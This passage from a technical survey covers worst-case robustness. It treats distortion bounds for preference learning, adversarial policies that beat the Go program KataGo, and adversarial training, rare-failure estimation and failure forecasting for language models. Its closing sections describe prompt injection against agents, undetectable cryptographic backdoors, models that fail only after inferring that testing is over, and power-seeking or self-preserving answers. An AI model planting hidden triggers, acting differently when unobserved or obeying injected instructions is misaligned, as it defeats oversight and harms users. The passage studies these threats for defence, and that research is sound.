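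The proofs of the bounds rest on one inequality. Let $p(x\succ y)$ be the share of people who choose $x$ over $y$, and let $U$ be average utility. Because $\sigma$ is steepest in the middle, two straight lines enclose it:

$$\beta\,[\ell\, U(x) - L\, U(y)] \;\le\; p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,[L\, U(x) - \ell\, U(y)]$$

with $L = 1/4$ and $\ell = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. The ratio $L/\ell$ is the unavoidable distortion. For Nash learning, the rest of the proof is short:

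1. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility.
2. The right-hand inequality then gives $0 \le L\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)$.
3. So $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})$ is at most $L/\ell$.

RLHF never compares its policy with $\pi^*$ directly. Without a KL limit, it gives the response $\hat x$ that wins most often against the responses in the comparison data. The best response $x^*$ wins no more often, but both win rates are against third responses, whose average utility $U(\mu)$ doesn't cancel:

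$$L\,U(\hat x) + (L-\ell)\,U(\mu) \;\ge\; \ell\, U(x^*)$$

Removing $U(\mu)$ requires the inequality a second time, which squares the factor. For $\beta=4.6$, the bound is 5.5 instead of 2.34.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose most people value response $c$ at 1, response $a$ at $1/\beta$ and response $b$ at 0, while a small minority values only $b$. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, which almost always wins. With $\beta=4.6$ and a minority of 3.5%, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, so $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. If the original model hardly ever produces $c$, the KL limit keeps $c$ rare, and RLHF favours $b$ over $a$, even though the average utility of $b$ is 0.035 and that of $a$ is 0.21. With $\beta=10$, a minority of two in 10,000 is enough to produce this result, and the average utility of $a$ is then about 500 times that of $b$.

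Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this exponential growth arises only when the comparison data look very different from the original model's output. If both members of each pair come from the original model and the designers clip extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as Nash learning's does. Designers often collect comparisons by sampling pairs from the original model, so this result is much more favourable to RLHF.

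### Small groups, hidden groups and individuals

A policy can have low distortion for the population as a whole but high distortion for a group within it. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, including groups that overlap. Their policy takes a user's group memberships as input and can adjust its responses to them. For each group, the distortion bound approaches $L/\ell$ relative to the best single mixture of responses for that group.

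The comparison error in this guarantee is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{Tp}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the group's share of users. So, as with rare groups in prediction, reaching a given error for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons as it would if the group included every user.

One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. In the worst of six groups, the method's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which trains on the whole population. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning gave a worse result for the worst group than no training did. The guarantee can't explain the method's good result, because with about 3,000 training comparisons, 95% confidence and a group containing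 half of the people, its formula allows an error of about 1.24, and the quantity it limits can never exceed 1.

Members of a group are protected only on average. The bound approaches 1 if the members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, but a group whose members disagree has the same problem as the whole population. Smaller groups would agree more but have fewer comparisons.

Training is even harder when nobody has labelled the groups. MaxMin-RLHF can infer them when each annotator makes many comparisons, though somebody has to choose the number of groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that even the average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues that suggests collecting richer answers, such as choices among three options. Forcing indifferent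 people to choose may also create apparent disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can distinguish this from lasting differences between people, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that some annotators may have had no preference before being asked.

### Treating disagreement as error

If there is one right answer, disagreement is a mistake to correct. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume an ideal judge and $M$ sources, such as annotators or reward models, that imitate it imperfectly. Over $K$ rounds, each source's choice probabilities may differ from the judge's by a total of at most $\omega$. Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm's cumulative regret, in the online-learning sense, is at most

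$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. With 10,000 rounds, 25 sources and $\omega=50$, the two terms are 20 and 50. Adding sources reduces only the first, because all the sources may be wrong in the same way. Pooling the answers as if they were unbiased can cost up to about $\omega\sqrt K$, or 5,000.

This works for occasional errors but not for lasting differences in values. A source that differs from the judge by 0.1 in every round has $\omega = 0.1K$, so the bound allows a constant loss per round. If that source speaks for a minority, the analysis counts the minority's preferences as error.

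### Should the worst-off group come first?

Chakraborty and colleagues justify maximin by the egalitarian rule that a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member. The best argument for applying this rule to language models is that the same people may lose out on prompt after prompt. When training maximises average utility, small gains for many users can outweigh those losses.

But choosing Z over Y in the opening example lowers the score of each majority member by five points to raise that of each minority member by one. Maximin would make the same choice even if the minority were one user in a million. A group that no response can please would also determine the choice for everyone else. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be too conservative and offer a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance.

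John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, restated in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), also provides a formal argument for adding up utilities. If individuals and society both rank gambles according to the standard axioms of expected utility, and society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society need not follow those axioms. The expected sum of utilities is the same whether a prize is handed to one of two equally deserving people or a coin toss decides who gets it, yet the coin toss seems fairer. The theorem also doesn't supply a common scale for different people's utilities, which comparisons don't provide either.

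Latham and Moharrami propose a compromise: maximise the main population's reward, minus a KL penalty, while keeping a protected group's expected reward from falling below a floor. In the opening example, if we ignore the penalty, a floor of 1 for the minority would mean giving X half the time and Y half the time, and the majority's expected reward would be 9. The floor applies to the average over prompts, so the group can still do badly on some of them. The floor's effect also depends on where zero is set on the group's reward scale. Designers can avoid that dependence by requiring a minimum improvement over the original model, but a group that the original model served badly would then start from a low baseline.

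## Go programs trained against opponents that seek their weaknesses

The board game Go has a known reward and can be simulated exactly. By contrast, a language model trained on people's preferences can go wrong because nobody knows the true reward, and a robot can go wrong because its simulator leaves something out. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. The rules determine who wins, both players see everything, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Each possible opponent is a level, and the uncertainty set contains all of them. If a program loses far more than half its games to some opponent, the cause must be the approximation gap.

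### What an exact equilibrium guarantees

Let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ beats opponent $\sigma$ when the players draw colours at random. One player's win is the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*, and the minimax theorem gives

$$\max_\pi\min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma) \;=\; \min_\sigma\max_\pi V(\pi,\sigma) \;=\; \tfrac12$$

A policy that achieves the maximum on the left is an equilibrium strategy. It wins at least half its games on average against every opponent, including one designed to beat it.

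*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out that a strategy with the best worst-case result need not make the most of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, whereas paper would win every time.

*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac12 - \min_\sigma V(\pi,\sigma)$$

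The opponent that achieves this minimum is the *best response* to $\pi$. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has about $10^{170}$ decision points. The exact exploitability would also be uninformative. Under scoring rules that exclude draws, one colour can force a win from the empty board. A program that never randomises either forces that win whenever it plays that colour, which gives it zero exploitability, or loses every game to some opponent, which gives it the maximum of 0.5. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about chess, where a strong program with one hidden flaw is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

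They therefore suggest training an adversary to see how hard the program is to beat. If the adversary wins a share $w$ of its games, exploitability is at least $w-\tfrac12$. This is only a lower bound, because a better adversary might win more. Even in a simplified form of two-player poker, their learned adversary achieved only 69% of the possible gain against a player who always calls.

### Why self-play should approach it

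KataGo, the program in most of these experiments, is open-source and learns by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the actual game results. *Visits* measure how much the program searches per move.

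In principle, this process ends at an equilibrium, where no modified version of the policy would beat a frozen copy of it more than half the time. No opponent of any kind then beats that copy more than half the time, so its exploitability is zero. In practice, training stops when the learning procedure finds no improvement, which is a much weaker condition. The search also mostly examines moves that the network already rates highly.

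Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies, as it would in rock-paper-scissors. Idealised versions provably converge, such as when each player responds to the average of the other's past play, but ordinary self-play may not. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such cycles matter less in real games as players get stronger.

Self-play seems to reduce exploitability in some games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained adversaries against successive versions of a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The adversaries' average gain fell from about 1.0 unit per round against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones.

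### An adversary that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained an adversary against it. Only the adversary was learning, whereas in the robot example both sides were. The adversary started from random weights and trained only on its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To let it win some early games, the researchers trained it first against old versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then gave KataGo more search.

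The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Once KataGo had a hard-coded rule about when it may pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games they played.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary that played by a different method. It won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. In tests of 50 games, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was therefore at least 0.47, close to the maximum. Training this adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo by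 the researchers' estimate, or 10% by a later one.

Amateurs can beat this adversary easily. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of large ring-shaped groups of its own stones. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and beat a KataGo bot online in over 90% of games. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

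### Positions that self-play seldom reaches

A program's win rate against its usual opponents is an average over the positions that arise in those games. Suppose ring-shaped groups decide one ordinary game in 10,000 and the program loses all of those games. This lowers its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. A match would need about 25 million games to bring its standard error down to that size, and training has similarly little evidence to learn from. An adversary that can steer the game towards such a position makes it occur every time. The $\varepsilon/\alpha$ bound on rare levels allows this kind of failure.

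KataGo's evaluations are also less stable away from common lines of play. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that in a new version of KataGo's opening library for small boards, most lines rated as draws stayed the same, but the evaluations of some less favoured moves changed a great deal. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards more than 30 lines wide.

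*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites a similar distinction by Zhou and Riis between champions and experts. A champion can beat its opponents without learning perfect play, especially in games such as Nim, where perfect play depends on a pattern across the whole position.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

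From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. After Tseng and colleagues continued the training, it won 65% against the December 2023 version. They also found an adversary that used a weakness unrelated to ring-shaped groups and won 91% at 512 visits.

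The developer then added positions from both new attacks. By May 2024, the attacks' win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, which won 75% of its games against the May 2024 version. They started from an existing adversary and used 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

*Iterated adversarial training* automates this exchange. In each of nine rounds, the program trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. It eventually lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, trained after the program's last round, won 59%. Two others, trained outside the nine rounds, won 81% and 91%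 when the program searched with 512 visits, but did badly when it searched more. The training also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a *vision transformer*. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained the transformer by ordinary self-play, with no adversarial games, and estimated that it played at top human level with 32,768 visits. An adversary adapted from the original one beat it in 78% of games at twice that many visits.

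The table gives the highest reported win rates against each program:

| Program | Adversaries used in its training | New adversary, 4,096 visits | New adversary, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | none used | 97% | not reported |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 0–3% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | about 3% | 59% | 42% |
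| Vision transformer | none used | not reported | 78% |

Training on a known attack therefore works well against that attack but much less well against a new one. The win rates below 50% are still evidence of a flaw, because players as weak as these adversaries would otherwise win almost no games. They don't prove that a program is exploitable, since an equally strong opponent would win half the time.

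A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is robust. In the iterated training, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their target programs, so someone who stopped at one of those rounds might have called the program robust. The ninth adversary beat all the earlier versions, and Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck. Similarly, the adversary trained against the December 2023 version won 27% of games against it at 65,536 visits, while the one trained against the May 2024 version won 35% against the same December program with about a quarter as much additional training.

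### Why the weakness persists

One explanation is that the programs had too little adversarial training. Defending against each known attack took little compute, but *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, notes that finding new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. In the iterated training, the adversaries used 18 times as much compute as the defence, which limited how many attacks the program could train against. The adversaries in all nine rounds used variants of the same idea. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. But the variants look almost the same to a human player, and amateurs can avoid the fatal mistakes nearly every time. The program seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general rule, so nobody knows how many examples would be enough.

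Another explanation is that the network is convolutional. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network passes information about a group's free neighbouring points from stone to stone. This method would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to teach the network a correct but more complex one. The developer was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason.

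Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found some support for this. They trained a convolutional network and a hybrid with some transformer layers on the same million human games. On 24 games played by the original adversary, the attack's estimated chance of success was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid. These figures measure robustness to a known attack. The pure transformer's 78% loss rate shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution, so network design may affect how serious the weakness is without being its cause.

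Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause, because a program that meets only copies of itself may never need to learn about some kinds of position. Without any further training, the original adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo and 2.5% against the transformer, all of which had learned by self-play. However, Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, which had learned from human games, was also vulnerable. Ring-shaped groups are rare in human games too, so the problem may be narrow training data in general.

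More varied opponents do help in other games. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared ways of training agents for a card game. Agents that played more often against fixed, varied opponents did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models), but finished near the bottom when the trained agents played each other. None of the outside opponents had been trained to exploit the agents, so the result concerns unfamiliar play, not the worst case. *GARIP* (2026) used newly trained adversaries in four small board games and found that a modified form of self-play was harder to exploit in the games where ordinary self-play cycled through strategies. Tseng and colleagues recommend training with populations of opponents but did not test this on Go.

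### Go programs in 2026

Recent matches show that KataGo is still much stronger in ordinary play than in the worst case. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing well, whereas the expert who copied the adversary had won after giving KataGo nine.

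In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can still beat the best programs with deliberately senseless play, even after giving them nine stones. The account in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) doesn't include program versions or game records, so it is only an anecdote.

KataGo released transformer networks of its own that month. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against them.

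## Language models trained against hostile and rare inputs

A language model can receive and produce almost any text, so somebody has to judge which outputs count as failures, whereas the rules of Go determine when a program has lost to an adversary. Some failures are also so serious that good average performance isn't enough. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests would give them about a thousand times a day if it received a billion requests a day.

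*Adversarial training* searches for inputs on which a model does badly and trains the model on them. Each input is a level, and the uncertainty set contains every input the adversary may use.

### The worst loss and the worst loss found

The usual formula comes from work on image classifiers by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker may add any change $\delta$ from a set $S$ to an image $x$, for example by altering each pixel by at most a fixed amount. If $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the network's weights, the objective is

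$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

This objective takes the worst case over changes to each image but averages over images, so a low value limits how many images remain easy to attack but doesn't rule them out. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the network gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. If the average worst-case loss is 0.05, an attacker can therefore fool the network on at most $0.05/0.69$, or about 7%, of images.

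That bound requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network. Mądry and colleagues used *projected gradient descent*. It starts from a random allowed change, repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back into $S$ whenever it leaves. If $\hat\delta$ is the change it finds, then

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) = L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y) + g(\theta,x), \qquad g \ge 0$$

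where $g$ is whatever the attack missed. Training reduces only the first term. It can do so by making the network classify the altered image correctly, or by making the harmful changes harder to find, and the measured loss is the same in both cases.

Mądry and colleagues argued that $g$ is small in practice. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, and conjectured only that gradient-based attacks won't find them. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly, and their network for CIFAR10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object, classified 46% correctly. Since $g$ is never negative, these figures are upper limits on accuracy under the worst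 possible attack.

### Proving a bound instead

*Certified* methods calculate an upper bound on the loss over all changes in $S$, so the true worst loss lies between the highest loss an attack finds and this bound. For a linear score $w\cdot x+b$, the calculation is exact. If no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the score changes by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. An image whose score is further than that from the decision threshold keeps its classification under every allowed change.

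The bound gets looser in deep networks. A simple method computes the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, and treats the ranges as independent. Suppose two units both copy an input between −0.1 and 0.1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two copies as independent. A robust network can therefore fail to get a certificate. Treating linked quantities as independent also makes a rectangular adversary in planning too pessimistic.

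For language models, choosing $S$ is the larger difficulty. Small changes to pixels leave the content of a photo alone, so a bound on their size fairly describes one kind of attack. But two requests for the same dangerous information may not share a single word. A proof that covers every swap of a word for a listed synonym gives no guarantee for other rewordings.

### What the adversary has to find

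A modest worst-case aim for a language model is that it never produces an output a careful overseer would call catastrophic, whatever the input. Mistakes and refusals count as acceptable, so the model does not have to answer every input well. This is a maximin objective with only two values, and a model that refuses everything is optimal for it. Developers therefore also need an ordinary measure of usefulness.

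Even the modest aim is hard to achieve. Suppose an adversary needs $2^N$ seconds of search to reach the $N$th distinct failure. It would then find 16 failures in a day, 24 in a year, and 34 in a thousand years. Together, the users of a popular model may try far more inputs than the adversary did.

Some failures may be too hard for any search to find. For example, a model could misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to write the input. If somebody later published the factors, the failure could occur in use.

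*Relaxed adversarial training* is a proposal for such cases. The adversary describes a kind of input, $\alpha$, instead of writing one. For any description,

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\ge\; P(\alpha)\;P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$$

The adversary looks for the description that maximises the right-hand side, which training tries to reduce. The description "inputs on which the model fails" makes the two sides equal but is not useful. "An input that contains the factors" is easy to write down, but the last term is hard to estimate without an example to run. Somebody would have to look inside the network and recognise the check for the factors, so the proposal depends on interpretability methods that can do this in a large model.

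### The injury classifier

The most thorough early test on language used people as the adversary. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model adds one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the system fails if a character is injured in that sentence. Injury means anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

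The system pairs an unmodified story generator with a 304-million-parameter classifier trained to score each completion for descriptions of injury. The system discards any completion that scores above a threshold and draws another. A failure is a completion that describes an injury but is not discarded.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. The researchers then ran three kinds of attack, adding the resulting examples to the training data after each:

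1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand, trying to get a low score from the classifier. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an earlier language model, paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This gave 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904.

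Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary snippets, so all four classifiers trained on the same amount of data. They then tested each one on 100,033 new snippets from the ordinary distribution, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The last column gives an estimate of how often an injury would get through when the classifier filters the generator's output.

| Classifier | Injuries missed | Failures per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
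|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

These differences are far too small to be meaningful. Distinguishing a true rate of 3.0 from one of 2.2 would take roughly three million labelled outputs for each classifier. The low rates come mostly from the strict threshold of about 0.2%. At that threshold, the filter rejected around a quarter of harmless snippets, yet people rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. The researchers did not test whether such a strict threshold would also work for open-ended tasks.

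Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. The average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions. Attacks that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that training had not removed.

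At one failure every 26 minutes, a hundred people working for eight hours would find about 1,800 failures, so the model is not well protected. The contractors were also not the strongest possible attackers. Their later examples tended to be borderline, such as a story that only implied an earlier death, but the researchers found more blatant injuries when they used the tool themselves. The researchers also tried to train a language model as the attacker but failed, partly because its examples were too similar.

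### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model passes $n$ independent random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Rates that would make a clean result less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred thousand tests without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion such tests. If there are two failures in $n$ tests, as there were for most of the injury classifiers, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $6.3/n$, so a classifier that missed 2 of 2,447 injuries could have a true miss rate as high as 0.26%.

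Whether that is good enough depends on how much people use the model. Someone who starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely, in the spirit of Laplace, and then sees $n$ clean tests should expect at least one failure in the next $m$ uses with probability

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

This probability is about one half when the model has been used as many times as it was tested, and close to one when it has been used a billion times after 100,000 tests.

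The $3/n$ bound applies only to inputs drawn from the tested distribution. It does not limit the failure rate on inputs that somebody chooses, for the same reason that a good average allows total failure on a rare set of levels. For the first injury classifier, finding a failure at random would have meant reading about 33,000 filtered completions, but a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes.

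Agents that read web pages and email routinely face inputs chosen by an attacker. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Developers can train against this with a second model that writes injections and keeps the ones that work. Any attack success rate they report depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could do better.

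### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Other methods try to estimate failure rates far below $1/n$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several on small models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model's top prediction would be a particular token, given random input from a known distribution. Wu and Hilton first found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

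*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the event is common, and corrects for the change:

$$P(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event on } x]\right]$$

For example, suppose 1% of inputs from $q$ cause the event, and each of those inputs is a million times less likely under the original distribution $p$ than under $q$. The estimate is then $0.01\times10^{-6}$, or one in 100 million. The method still has to find inputs that cause the event, and its estimate is zero if it finds none. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find them.

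*Activation extrapolation* doesn't need an example of an input that produces the token. The best version splits the model's final internal state from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It assumes that the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If the model produces the token only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 runs, independence implies a probability of one in 100 million. The true probability could be anywhere from zero to one in 10,000.

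Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling must fail wherever its search for inputs fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of each hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

They also point out that developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because it means finding bad inputs and training on them. Training with activation extrapolation would be new, because it could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found. Developers might use a very broad distribution that gives a little probability to every input the model could meet, including inputs from which it could infer that testing was over.

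That is a long way off, because the experiments covered only single output tokens, whereas serious failures involve long outputs or sequences of actions. Each input token was also drawn independently, so most inputs were nonsense. The estimates are not upper bounds either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the input search often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

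The new method reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the token, generates variations on them, and repeats with a stricter cut-off. A probability of one in a billion becomes, say, nine successive steps of one in ten. The variations come from a fitted model of typical internal states, so any error in that model carries over into the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate in two of the three models and roughly tied in the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is probably the preferable error in a safety check.

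### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied full-sized models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's outputs are random, so a request that it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the chance that a response to a request shows the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Even if this probability is only 1 in 100,000 for each request, a million requests will almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer.

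Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and fits $C$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose $Q$ is one in a million at $n=100$ and one in 10,000 at $n=1{,}000$. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the formula predicts 2.67 at $n=10{,}000$ and 1.78 at $n=100{,}000$. These correspond to chances of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests could easily have produced no harmful answer at all.

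For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, forecasts extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the settings for this task, the method underestimated the highest risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. On multiple-choice questions with up to 90,000 different system prompts, the method also forecast fairly well how likely a power-seeking or self-preserving answer would be under the worst prompt.

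The forecasts assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test and that people don't adapt to the model's answers. Ten data points determine the whole curve, and no deployment in the experiments was more than a thousand times the size of the test. The method extrapolates from signs of risk in the test data, so it can't forecast the failures of a model that is perfectly safe on every ordinary request but always fails on one secret phrase.

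### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Someone who controls a model's training can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger, such as a phrase, that changes the model's behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search can find certain backdoors.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a check based on a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

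1. The classifier treats the least important digits of an application as a possible signature on the rest.
2. If the signature is valid, it gives whatever answer the company wants.
3. Otherwise it gives the honest classifier's answer.

Finding an application on which the two classifiers differ requires forging a signature, which is supposed to be infeasible, so adversarial training would find no such applications to train on. In the earlier formula, the loss found would match that of a model without the backdoor, and the backdoor's whole effect would be in the missed term $g$. Reading the weights might reveal a signature check, but it wouldn't supply a valid signature.

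A second construction hides even the existence of the check. It applies to a particular way of training simple classifiers from random features. The company follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and data.

This also limits certification. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and a tampered version produces classifiers for which some small change to any input causes an error, but no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds. An efficient certifier that never approves a vulnerable classifier must then reject nearly all the robust ones too, because otherwise it would be such a test.

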